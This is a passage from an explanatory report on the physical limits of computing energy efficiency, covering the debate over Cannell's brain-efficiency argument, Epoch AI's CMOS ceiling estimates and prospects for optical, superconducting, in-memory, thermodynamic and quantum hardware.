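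Finally, he writes that if the brain were six orders of magnitude short of the limit, an AI that matched it might compress some two decades of hardware progress into a much shorter time. If the brain is already near the limit, reaching its level will use up most of the possible improvement, leaving little for a sudden leap.

### The replies

A reliable bit needs a good deal of energy, but physics does not force a machine to dissipate it. DaemonicSigil observes that Cannell's formula assumes the machine dissipates all of the signal's energy, and that Michael Frank, one of Cannell's sources for the formula, explains how to recover part of it. On a wire, this means raising the supply voltage gradually so that the current stays small. The heat is then about (RC/t) × CV², where R is the resistance and t is the charging time. Charging over ten times RC wastes about a tenth of CV² instead of half.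 Slower charging wastes even less, and the wire's length sets no minimum.

This technique, called adiabatic charging, disproves the claimed physical minimum on the energy lost in moving a bit, but it slows the circuit and needs a power supply that can take energy back. Cannell answered that conventional computers do dissipate all of the signal's energy, which is true, but they do so because of how people build them.

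The tiles are the weakest premise. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, considers a wire 100 micrometres long. If a transistor raises the wire's voltage over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage rises along the whole wire together, because a signal crosses it in about a picosecond. No part of the wire holds an old bit that its neighbour must overwrite, so Landauer's reasoning doesn't apply. A commenter on the post traced the tiles to papers by Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov, who used them to model chips packed as densely as possible, in which each switch must copy its output to several others. The same work uses the ordinary capacitance formula for long wires.

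There is also a direct counterexample in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reprints a calculation by a commenter called spxtr for a 100-metre commercial coaxial cable. Of 1 watt sent in at 5 GHz, 94 milliwatts come out and 906 turn into heat. The cable's theoretical maximum data rate is 160 billion bits per second, at which the loss would be about 0.05 fJ per bit per millimetre, 200 times below the bottom of Cannell's range. No real receiver reaches that rate, but even at 5 billion bits per second the loss would be only 1.8 fJ per bit per millimetre, and the sender could cut the power a thousandfold before thermal noise became a problem.

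The cable uses less energy than the floor because it works as a transmission line, in which a pulse charges only the stretch it is passing through and carries its energy along. Cannell later regretted calling his limit fundamental and recast it as a trade-off between energy and space. That version is much more plausible, because the cable is over two centimetres thick, while wires on a chip can be tens of nanometres wide and have far too much resistance for pulses to travel well.

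Byrnes thinks Cannell's number fits real wires by coincidence, and that wires use that much energy because of the voltage transistors need. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, and at room temperature it takes at least 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold. Reliable switching therefore takes about 500 millivolts. A wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal clearly above its thermal noise. Because energy is proportional to the square of voltage, using 500 millivolts for both makes the wire use about 500,000 times as much energy as it needs, which Byrnes rounds to six orders of magnitude.

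Recovering that factor would require a switch that works at about a millivolt, or a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor. Byrnes describes several candidates, including mechanical relays and stacks of material that turn voltage into strain and back. He believes some rest on sound physics, but he is "not particularly holding [his] breath" for any to reach commercial chips. The possibility of lower voltage is therefore another reason to reject the floor, but it offers chip makers little for now.

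Cannell accepts that superconductors and light escape his limit, but he dismisses superconductors. DaemonicSigil objects that some already work at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cooling them would still use part of the energy saved. Even a perfect refrigerator uses 2.9 joules to pump each joule of heat from 77 kelvin to room temperature, and it would also have to remove the heat from the transistors attached to the wires.

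An optical link spends most of its energy converting signals at the two ends, so the energy it uses barely depends on distance. Cannell cites a device that uses 5 pJ per bit. That device uses less energy than a wire beyond 5 centimetres if the wire uses 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, or beyond 17 centimetres at Dally and Vishkin's figure of 30 fJ. Optical links therefore suit connections between chips and racks better than wiring inside a chip. Byrnes agrees with Cannell, and knows of no plan for optical links efficient enough to replace most on-chip wiring.

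Cannell's figure for synapses has a similar weakness. He estimates that an analogue 8-bit multiplication needs about 6,000 eV. DaemonicSigil replies that a digital one needs less than 0.32 eV in principle, though that figure ignores the losses in each gate. If every gate in the 480-gate circuit described earlier dissipated a full 59 kT barrier, the circuit would use about 730 eV, excluding its wires. That is still only about an eighth of Cannell's minimum.

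The energy needed to move a bit has no universal minimum that grows with distance. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who offered the prize in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, moved from sympathy to scepticism and judged that the tile model "seems likely invalid". He called himself a layman and awarded the prizes for new arguments rather than correct ones, so his verdict adds little to the physical argument.

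Cannell's practical point about memory is much better supported. He calculates that reading 10^15 bits of weights, his estimate for a brain-sized network, from memory 3 centimetres away would take about 3 kilojoules. At HBM3e's 3.44 pJ per bit, it would take 3.4 kilojoules. Reading the weights 100 times a second would therefore take over 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this energy use because it stores each weight in the synapse that uses it.

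### Brain and chip in FLOP per joule

The brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do the brain's tasks. One method multiplies the number of signals that cross synapses each second, about 10^13 to 10^15, by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%.

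The brain uses about 20 watts. Dividing its equivalent FLOP/s by this power gives its equivalent efficiency, which the table compares with Blackwell Ultra's peak of 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 8 bits.

| FLOP/s needed to match the brain | Brain's equivalent FLOP/J | Comparison with the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | Chip 7 times as efficient |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | Brain 14 times as efficient |
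| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | Brain 1,400 times as efficient |
| 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | Brain 14 million times as efficient |

The last row lies above the Landauer ceiling for a machine that erases ten bits per operation. The brain can still be within the limit, because a digital imitation could need far more operations than the brain's own processes correspond to. A comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* makes the same distinction, noting that Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to model the brain, not an "amount of computation" that the brain performs.

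Cannell's conclusion depends heavily on which figure in Carlsmith's range is right. The previous section's ceiling for ordinary gates that dissipate a full barrier at each switch was 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/J. If matching the brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain is within a factor of 3.4 of that ceiling, and Cannell's claim about conventional computers looks about right. At 10^15 FLOP/s the gap is 340-fold, and at 10^13 it is 34,000-fold. Cannell considers that range needlessly wide. He counts one to ten operations per synaptic signal, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. His estimate puts the brain at least two orders of magnitude below the ceiling, although the ceiling leaves out the wires.

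Peak efficiency also overstates how efficiently the chip runs small jobs. When Blackwell Ultra runs the layer for a single token, it performs only 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Golden and colleagues found that NVIDIA's chips tend to draw 45 to 60% of their rated power while generating text, a job limited by memory. If that holds for Blackwell Ultra, its efficiency on the one-token job is about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/J, and the brain is at least 20 times as efficient even in the table's first row. Batching recovers most of the loss. Cannell imagines about 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 brain-sized models together, at a kilowatt or less for each.

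The final step of his argument, from the brain's efficiency to the pace of AI, is weak even if the brain is close to the limit, because AI does not have to run on the brain's 20 watts. A limit near the brain's efficiency would restrict how many AI systems the world could run, but it would not stop any one of them from outperforming a person. Twenty Blackwell Ultra chips reach 10^17 FLOP/s at 8 bits and draw 28 kilowatts, which costs under three dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A participant in the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculated that the world's entire power output of under 5 terawatts could run at most 250 million AI systems at 20 kilowatts each, and added that GPU production was by far the tighter constraint.

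## How much more efficient can today's kind of chip become?

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of how energy-efficient CMOS, today's standard transistor technology, can become. It estimates a ceiling of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers, which it converts to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J at 16 bits. That is roughly 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

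### The formula and its inputs

Ho and colleagues add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

The wire term uses the full CV², because each wire both charges and discharges.

They estimate the energy per switch by starting from Landauer's limit and adding one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. They assume that a transistor loses all of this energy every time it switches. The 59 kT barrier calculated earlier for an AI chip, 2.4 × 10^-19 joules, is within their range.

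The estimate of the number of switches starts from a simple multiplier for 4-bit whole numbers, which has about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in one clock tick, so the minimum is 30 switches. The maximum of 3,000 assumes ten times as many transistors, with nearly all of them switching. Real chips have a lot of overhead. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a tick. Even if only a third of them are used for that arithmetic, that is ten times as many as a 16-bit multiplier needs.

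Each switching transistor charges at least one wire, so the range for wires is also 30 to 3,000. Ho and colleagues estimate that a wire is about five times as long as the gate pitch, the spacing between neighbouring transistors, which makes it 240 nanometres at today's 48-nanometre pitch. For their longest wire, they use the pitch that the industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems projects for 2037. For their shortest, they assume a transistor gate half a nanometre long, the size of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal.

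Capacitance per metre did not fall noticeably between 2007 and 2022, but they allow for a tenfold drop. They let the supply voltage, which is about 0.7 volts today, range from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They leave out leakage, the current that seeps through transistors that are switched off. They calculate that it would use about a hundredth of a watt in a chip with 80 billion of the best modern transistors.

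### From ranges to a ceiling

Ho and colleagues combine these ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, calculates the FLOP/J, and repeats this many times. It picks values uniformly on a log scale, so a voltage between 0.1 and 0.2 is as likely as one between 0.2 and 0.4. The simulation also gives the inputs random correlations, so they may tend to rise and fall together or move in opposite directions. Ho and colleagues call this step ad hoc, but they think treating the inputs as independent would make the result look too certain.

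The model's results average 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J on a log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. Results within one standard deviation of that average are 41 to 1,040 times the H100's efficiency. This is close to the published range of 50 to 1,000 times, so about a third of the model's results fall outside the published range.

The table below shows how much each input matters when it varies across its range and the others stay at their midpoints on a log scale.

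| Input | Range | Ceiling, in 10^15 FLOP/J at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | 2.8 to 16 |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 1.6 to 17 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 2.6 to 16 |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 3.7 to 15 |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | 4.4 to 14 |

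With every input at its midpoint, the formula gives 9.3 × 10^15, twice the published average. The simulation gives a lower figure because one of the two energies is often much larger than the other and makes up most of the sum.

The ceiling depends most on the numbers of switches and wires. Both depend mainly on how much circuitry a designer can remove from around a multiplier, which physics does not determine. Because the two estimates rest on the same reasoning, they would probably rise or fall together, and the ceiling would then range from 0.9 to 93 × 10^15.

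Voltage matters most for the claim of a 200-fold improvement. In Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100, an operation switches roughly 14,800 transistors, and each charges 240 nanometres of wire to 1 volt. Moving from those values to the midpoints cuts the wire energy 800-fold. Lower voltage accounts for a factor of 17, shorter wires for 5, and lower capacitance and fewer wires for about 3 each. (Transistor energy and the lopsided sum bring the total gain back down to 200.)

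That factor of 17 assumes a chip running at about a quarter of a volt, which is optimistic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* cites simulations in which a multiplier used the least energy at around 0.2 volts. Below that, the circuit runs so slowly that leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. The paper also cites a 2022 article by Suman Datta and colleagues that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, made up of 0.2 volts to keep leakage low and 0.3 to drive enough current. Nearly two-fifths of the voltages sampled to estimate the ceiling are below 0.2 volts, and nine in ten are below 0.5. Fixing the voltage at 0.5 and leaving the other inputs at their midpoints lowers the ceiling from 9.3 × 10^15 to 3.5 × 10^15, which would shrink the 200-fold improvement to less than 100-fold.

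The wire lengths are optimistic too, because they cover only wires inside the arithmetic circuits, not those to memory. At the ceiling, a 4-bit operation would use 0.2 femtojoules. Reading one 4-bit number from HBM3e takes about 14 picojoules, about as much energy as 65,000 such operations. A chip could approach the ceiling only if it reused each number tens of thousands of times or had far more energy-efficient memory.

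### Comparing chips at equal precision

Ho and colleagues convert their 4-bit ceiling to 16 bits by assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one.

The energy needed for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, reproduces Horowitz's measurements, in which an 8-bit whole-number multiplication took 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit one took 3.1, or 15.5 times as much energy for four times the bits. The energy for addition rose slightly less than in proportion to the bits, from 0.03 picojoules at 8 bits to 0.1 at 32.

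AI chips both multiply and add, and their running totals need many bits even when the inputs have few. By the gate counts used earlier, a 4-bit multiplier has 64 gates and a 16-bit one has 1,408. Including a 160-gate adder with each raises the counts to 224 and 1,568, a ratio of seven. Blackwell Ultra is actually six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. The square rule therefore exaggerates the difference, and the error is probably in the 4-bit ceiling, because Ho and colleagues' minimum count covers only a multiplier. The adder matters little at 16 bits, so the first row of the next table is the most reliable.

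| Precision | Ceiling, FLOP/J | H100 | Blackwell Ultra | Ceiling relative to Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 160 times |
| 8 bits | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 330 times |
| 4 bits | 4.7 × 10^15 | – | 1.1 × 10^13 | 440 times |

Meta's MTIA is more efficient than Blackwell Ultra at 16 bits. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists it at up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J. At 16 bits, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra, so it is more efficient than Blackwell Ultra only if it draws less than about 2,200 watts.

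### Fewer bits or better transistors

Blackwell Ultra, released in 2025, performs 3.8 times as many operations per joule at 4 bits as the H100, released in 2022, performs at 8 bits. The smaller number format accounts for a factor of 3. At equal precision, the gain is only 1.26-fold, or about 8% a year.

For the same two chips, efficiency grew 56% a year if an operation counts the same whatever its precision, but about 24% a year by the measure Epoch AI uses to track the value of chips, which multiplies operations by bits. Both figures come from one pair of chips, judged by rated power, and other pairs look better. Epoch AI reports that the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is 32% a year.

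Dally's breakdown of a longer period points the same way. He calculates that the inference speed of a single NVIDIA chip rose 1,000-fold in ten years, and divides the gain like this:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Smaller number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 |

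These factors describe speed. Chips also drew more power over the decade, so the gain per joule was smaller.

On the older chips that Dally uses as his example, fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs took about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. NVIDIA then introduced instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and do 110 to 160 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead. Removing the remaining overhead would save only about a fifth of the energy, so designers cannot repeat the 12.5-fold gain from improving instructions.

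Number formats have little room left to shrink either, though Dally suggests better 4-bit ones. One stores the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition and cuts the worst rounding error from 33% to 9%. Better manufacturing contributed a 2.5-fold improvement in ten years, just under 10% a year.

### How long the room lasts

Published estimates of how fast energy efficiency improves range from 26 to 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years for AI chips (26% a year) and every 2.7 years for GPUs in general (29% a year), both at 32 bits and without the special circuits for matrix multiplication. Epoch AI's later figure for leading chips is 40% a year, or a doubling every two years. The conflicting 2.7-year doubling time mentioned earlier is probably left over from the 2023 study.

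The next table shows how many years of growth, at different rates, would exhaust the possible efficiency gains over the H100. The 10% column roughly matches Dally's rate for gains from manufacturing alone.

| Ceiling relative to the H100 | Years at 10% a year | At 28% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 41 | 16 | 12 |
| 200 times | 56 | 21 | 16 |
| 1,000 times | 72 | 28 | 21 |

If efficiency improves by 28% a year from 2022, chips would reach a 200-fold gain in about 2044, or in 2038 at 40% a year. The twentyfold uncertainty in the ceiling shifts these dates by only 9 to 12 years, because the time needed depends on the logarithm of the gain. Starting instead from Blackwell Ultra's 16-bit efficiency in 2025 shifts them by about two years.

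Training could run short of energy sooner. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* gives the example of a year-long training run that uses as much energy as the whole world did in 2021. At the 16-bit efficiency ceiling, that run would perform about 10^35 FLOP, some 300 million times as much as Grok 4's training. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach that level in only 12 years.

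### Will progress stall earlier?

For decades, shrinking transistors made chips more efficient almost automatically. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, recounts Robert Dennard's 1974 explanation. Halving a transistor's dimensions and voltage halves its capacitance and reduces the energy per switch to an eighth. Four times as many transistors fit in the same area and switch twice as fast, so the chip does eight times the work for the same power.

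Supply voltage stopped falling in proportion to transistor dimensions in the early 2000s because leakage rises exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which a transistor turns on. Without a lower supply voltage, halving the dimensions only halves the energy per switch. Gonzalez, Gordon and Horowitz calculated in *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS* (1997) that chips of the day would be most efficient below 0.5 volts. Almost three decades later, the usual supply voltage is still around 0.7 volts.

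Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, can therefore continue for a while without making chips much more efficient. The industry road map that Ho and colleagues use projects that gate pitch will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and voltage will fall to 0.6 volts, with no change in capacitance per metre. According to their formula, these changes would cut the energy needed to charge each wire by a factor of only 1.7 in 15 years, or less than 4% a year. Any further gain in efficiency would have to come from charging fewer wires per operation.

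The usual reply is that people have long predicted an end to these gains and have been wrong. In the early 2000s, an earlier version of the same road map projected that leakage would dominate chips' power use by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then cut leakage by orders of magnitude by adopting FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon. In 2014, the designers of one AI chip found that leakage took less than 2% of its energy. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned that the total power of chips with many processors would limit their performance within a few years, but Dally's thousandfold gain came in the decade or so that followed.

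This record is good evidence against forecasts of a sudden stop, but weaker evidence that gains of 40% a year will continue. The National Research Council was right that power would be the constraint, and designers got around it mostly with smaller number formats and larger instructions. Those two changes account for a factor of 200 in Dally's 1,000-fold gain, and both are now largely used up. Someone may find a replacement, as the inventors of the FinFET did, but none of these trends guarantees it. Company targets are more optimistic. According to Quartz's *AI has a huge power problem. Solving it won't be easy*, AMD aims to make a whole rack 20 times as efficient by 2030. Gains from lower precision and better links can count toward a target for whole racks, so it is weak evidence about transistors. At fixed precision, chip efficiency seems most likely to grow more slowly, perhaps 10 to 25%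 a year, with the ceiling still decades away.

### Efficiency that is already for sale

A large gain is possible with today's transistors. Dally describes a test chip that NVIDIA made with a 5-nanometre process. It reached 9.6 × 10^13 operations per joule when running at 0.46 volts on 4-bit numbers, half of which were zeros. That is nine times Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit efficiency and about a fiftieth of Ho and colleagues' ceiling. The chip measures only 0.15 square millimetres, and a full product would also use energy for HBM and for links to other chips.

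The drawback is that chips run slower at lower voltage. The test chip's clock ranges from 152 MHz to 1,760 MHz, and the lowest voltage presumably goes with the slowest clock. If so, an operator running chips at that voltage would need almost 12 times as much silicon to match the throughput of the same design at full speed.

At 2023 prices, the electricity saved by low-voltage chips would have been worth far less than the extra chips needed. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so cutting its power use by 90% would have saved about $2,700, less than a tenth of the price of another chip. Low-voltage chips would make sense if power became much scarcer than silicon, but otherwise they would shift the bottleneck from power supply to chip manufacturing.

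## Could a different kind of computer bring a sudden gain?

Ordinary transistor logic may still become about 200 times more efficient, but over decades. Researchers are building computers that work on other principles, and some expect them to use a thousand or ten thousand times less energy than a GPU. These estimates usually cover one part of a machine or one small task, and most of the gain disappears in a complete system.

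### How a system dilutes a gain

If a part uses a fraction f of a system's energy and a new device makes that part g times as efficient, the gain for the whole system is

1 / (1 − f + f/g)

If arithmetic uses 40% of a computer's energy and a new design reduces that to zero, the other 60% remains, so total energy use falls by a factor of only 1.7. If the new design also needs signal converters that use 20% of the original total, the factor drops to 1.25.

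| Share of energy the new device takes over | Device 10× better | 100× better | 10,000× better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6× | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5.0× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 17× | 20× |

In Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, Nicholas Harris, founder of the optical chip company, applies this reasoning to carbon-nanotube transistors. Wires use about half of a processor's energy, so even perfect transistors would only double its efficiency, and the energy used by memory would reduce the gain further.

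### Slow circuits and cold circuits

Reversible logic can avoid Landauer's limit because it erases no information. Its more immediate benefit is that it suits adiabatic charging, in which voltages are raised gradually so that a circuit can recover most of its energy. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, says that energy per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed. A circuit running at a tenth of the speed uses about a tenth of the energy per operation, so matching the original throughput takes ten times as many circuits.

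Each circuit also grows, because it needs extra lines to preserve its inputs and extra steps to undo intermediate results. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) also predicts that converted chips will take more area. As with the low-voltage chips described earlier, the electricity saved is worth far less than the extra silicon unless power becomes very scarce. *RENESIS* recommends adiabatic circuits for repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, and matrix multiplication fits that description well. For now, though, the work on these circuits is research on design methods, and battery-powered devices are an obvious market.

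Superconducting logic is fast as well as efficient. Its switches, called Josephson junctions, pass voltage pulses that last a few picoseconds and use energy in the attojoule range (10^-18 joules). According to *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unusual computing materials, these circuits can run at tens to hundreds of gigahertz but must be cooled to about 4 kelvin.

If each of the 240 gate operations in an 8-bit FLOP used one attojoule, the FLOP would take 0.24 femtojoules (fJ), about 1,200 times less than the 280 fJ Blackwell Ultra uses. But even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature. With that energy included, the total is 18 fJ and the advantage falls to 16-fold. If the refrigerator needed ten times the ideal energy, the advantage would fall to 1.6-fold, before counting the energy used by memory.

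*Beyond Silicon* reports that cooling and support electronics use from tens of watts to kilowatts, far more than the junctions do. Connecting the cold circuits to ordinary chips also takes a lot of power, because the cold circuits run on millivolts and ordinary chips on about a volt. Plans to use these circuits for AI are still at an early stage. *Digital-analog concept for superconducting perceptron-like neural networks* (2026) reports the fabrication of a single artificial neuron, which it calls a first step.

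### Multiplying with light

When light passes through most materials, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the light's passage can perform a matrix multiplication. For N inputs and N outputs, the light does N² multiplications while the electronics handle only 2N numbers.

*Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the most complete measured example, Lightmatter's optical processor. It performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That comes to 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, less than half of Blackwell Ultra's rated efficiency at 16 bits, and Blackwell Ultra is 38 times as fast. Lightmatter's processor does achieve the accuracy that earlier optical chips lacked. It ran existing models without retraining, and its results came close to those of 32-bit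 arithmetic. The models were small, though. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* lists image classifiers, the language model BERT, an Atari game player, and a miniature text generator using a small Shakespeare dataset.

Much of the difficulty comes from converting between electronic and optical signals. Physics World reports that the processor has four cores of 128 by 128 units. Each pass through a core does 16,384 multiplications and requires converting 256 numbers (128 inputs and 128 outputs), which is 64 multiplications per conversion. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses a model in which an input converter's power doubles with every added bit, so going from 4 bits to 8 takes 16 times as much power.

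The cores also hold few weights compared with a large model. If each unit holds one weight, the four cores hold 65,536 and must process a layer of 100 million weights in about 1,500 pieces. Processing many tokens before changing the weights reduces the loading needed per token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites modelling in which optical hardware saved energy mainly with large models and large batches. Lightmatter now focuses on optical links between ordinary chips, and Harris concedes that data transfer would hold back a computer even if its arithmetic used almost no energy.

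Training with light is harder because the weights keep changing. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using light for only one step, multiplying by a huge, fixed, random matrix. Their device does this by shining a patterned laser beam through a cloudy material and photographing the result. Training normally passes error signals back through the model layer by layer. The team instead used the random matrix to send them to all the blocks at once, and conventional hardware did the rest.

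They trained a language model with 1.07 billion parameters this way, of which 330 million received the optical signals directly. Training took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours for the standard method in the same configuration, even though they had cut the model's context to 24 tokens. The device can handle a million inputs and two million outputs, and at full size it does 1,500 trillion operations per second on under 30 watts, but the language task used matrices of only about 1,000 by 1,000. On a simpler kind of network, with 96 layers of 3,080 neurons each, the optical method finally caught up with the GPU, taking 13.09 milliseconds per training example against 13.39. That 2% lead came at the limit of the GPU's memory, and the trend is promising but not yet a reason to replace GPUs.

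Bigger claims have come from companies and the press. Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026) announced a server that runs Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in real time. Electronics360's *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time* (2026) reports that the server is available for evaluation and that, according to Lumai, it uses up to 90% less energy. If independent tests confirm that figure for the whole server, the result would be much more important than another fast optical core.

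### Multiplying inside memory

An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. A voltage applied to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The memory does the multiplication and addition itself, so the chip doesn't have to fetch the weights.

Fetching weights takes nearly all the energy in the one-token job described earlier, so the possible saving is very large. With 10,000 tokens, however, fetching data takes just over 1% of the energy. Operators who batch their work have already made most of that saving, so the advantage for them depends on how little energy the chip uses for arithmetic.

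*SMART-AIMC* (2026) puts analogue summation at about ten times the efficiency of digital, but notes that the converters that turn the sums back into digital numbers use most of the whole block's energy. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites an analysis of one design, ISAAC, in which the circuits around the memory used roughly half the energy. Memory cells that used no energy would therefore only about double that design's efficiency. Where electrical noise sets the limit, each extra bit of converter precision takes about four times the power, so four more bits take about 256 times as much.

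Small analogue blocks have nonetheless achieved high efficiency. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) cites an earlier 8-bit block rated at 20.7 trillion operations per joule, nearly six times Blackwell Ultra's rating, although Blackwell Ultra's figure covers a complete product with 288 gigabytes of memory. Chips without analogue circuits can also gain some of this efficiency. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that NorthPole, a chip that keeps its memory next to its arithmetic, has up to five times the H100's efficiency on vision tasks.

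Capacity is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The design in *3D-NAND-CIM* fits 4.8 million weights into a square millimetre, so 100 billion weights would take about 21,000 square millimetres, or 30% of a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Published demonstrations are far smaller. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a speech recogniser and the compact language model ALBERT. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, warns that digital work and conversion can still dominate if only part of a model fits the memory arrays. The stored record of each user's conversation is poorly suited to these arrays because it grows with every token. Training is even less suited to them, since it changes every weight at every step, and flash memory is slow to write and wears out.

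### Computing with noise

Thermodynamic computers use the random electrical noise that other chips suppress. Their basic part is the pbit, a circuit that flips between 0 and 1 with a probability set by an input voltage. In a grid of pbits, each pbit shifts its neighbours' probabilities. After enough flips, the grid settles into patterns that reflect the strengths of the connections between pbits. Training adjusts those strengths until the patterns resemble real data.

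The best-known claim for this hardware is a 10,000-fold energy saving, from Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. Most of the team works for Extropic, a company developing such chips. Their design makes an image by removing noise in up to eight steps. Each step updates a grid of 70 by 70 cells about 250 times, at roughly 2 fJ per cell per update:

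8 × 250 × 70² × 2 fJ ≈ 20 nanojoules per image

The team measured the energy use of a real random-bit circuit, but estimated the rest from physical models and simulated the complete machine on GPUs. The images were tiny black-and-white pictures of clothing. The estimate for GPUs is, if anything, generous, because it assumes that they reach their rated efficiency.

The energy saving was diluted on a harder task, generating small colour photographs, because the task also needed an ordinary neural network to translate between pixels and pbits. This network was a tenth the size of one that did the whole job, so total energy fell about tenfold. Better pbits could not improve on that, because the network would still use a tenth of the original energy.

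Larger grids may not solve the problem. Adding hidden pbits improved the images only when each pbit also had more connections, which require more wiring and energy. Jelinčič and colleagues themselves consider it naive to expect an easily wired layout to suit arbitrarily complex data.

Extropic has since finished designing a larger chip, Z1. According to the company's *From One to One Billion* (2026), Z1 has 269,568 pbits and 215,904 adjustable connection strengths, and uses less than a watt. Extropic promises early access in 2027 and a cluster of a billion pbits. The cluster would need about 3,700 chips, with about 800 million connection strengths in total, which is fewer than the parameters in Wang and colleagues' modest language model.

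A rival, Normal Computing, first tested its CN101 chip in August 2025. In *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), ARIA, the British agency that funds the project, describes a 1,000-fold gain as a target on the company's road map and says it is unclear how far the approach can scale. Kerem Çamsarı, whose group built a computer with a million p-bits, says in UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* that the real question is whether such hardware can beat conventional machines on cost and speed, even for the tasks that suit it.

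### Why quantum computers don't help much

Quantum computers can solve certain problems in far fewer steps than ordinary ones, but each step is very slow. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, estimate a speed disadvantage of 10^13. A factor of about 1,000 comes from slower operations, 100 from error correction, and 10^8 from the parallel GPU hardware that the same money buys.

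The standard way to multiply two N-by-N matrices takes about N³ steps, and a quantum method takes about N². Ignoring smaller factors, the quantum method is faster only when N exceeds 10^13, while the layers of today's models are around 10^4 wide. Many quantum algorithms also need a special memory for loading ordinary data, and nobody has built a practical version of it.

Some tasks could benefit more. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof of exponential advantage in certain kinds of classification and data compression. Practical use still requires large, fast quantum computers that correct their own errors. Faster classification also would not speed up the matrix multiplications in a language model.

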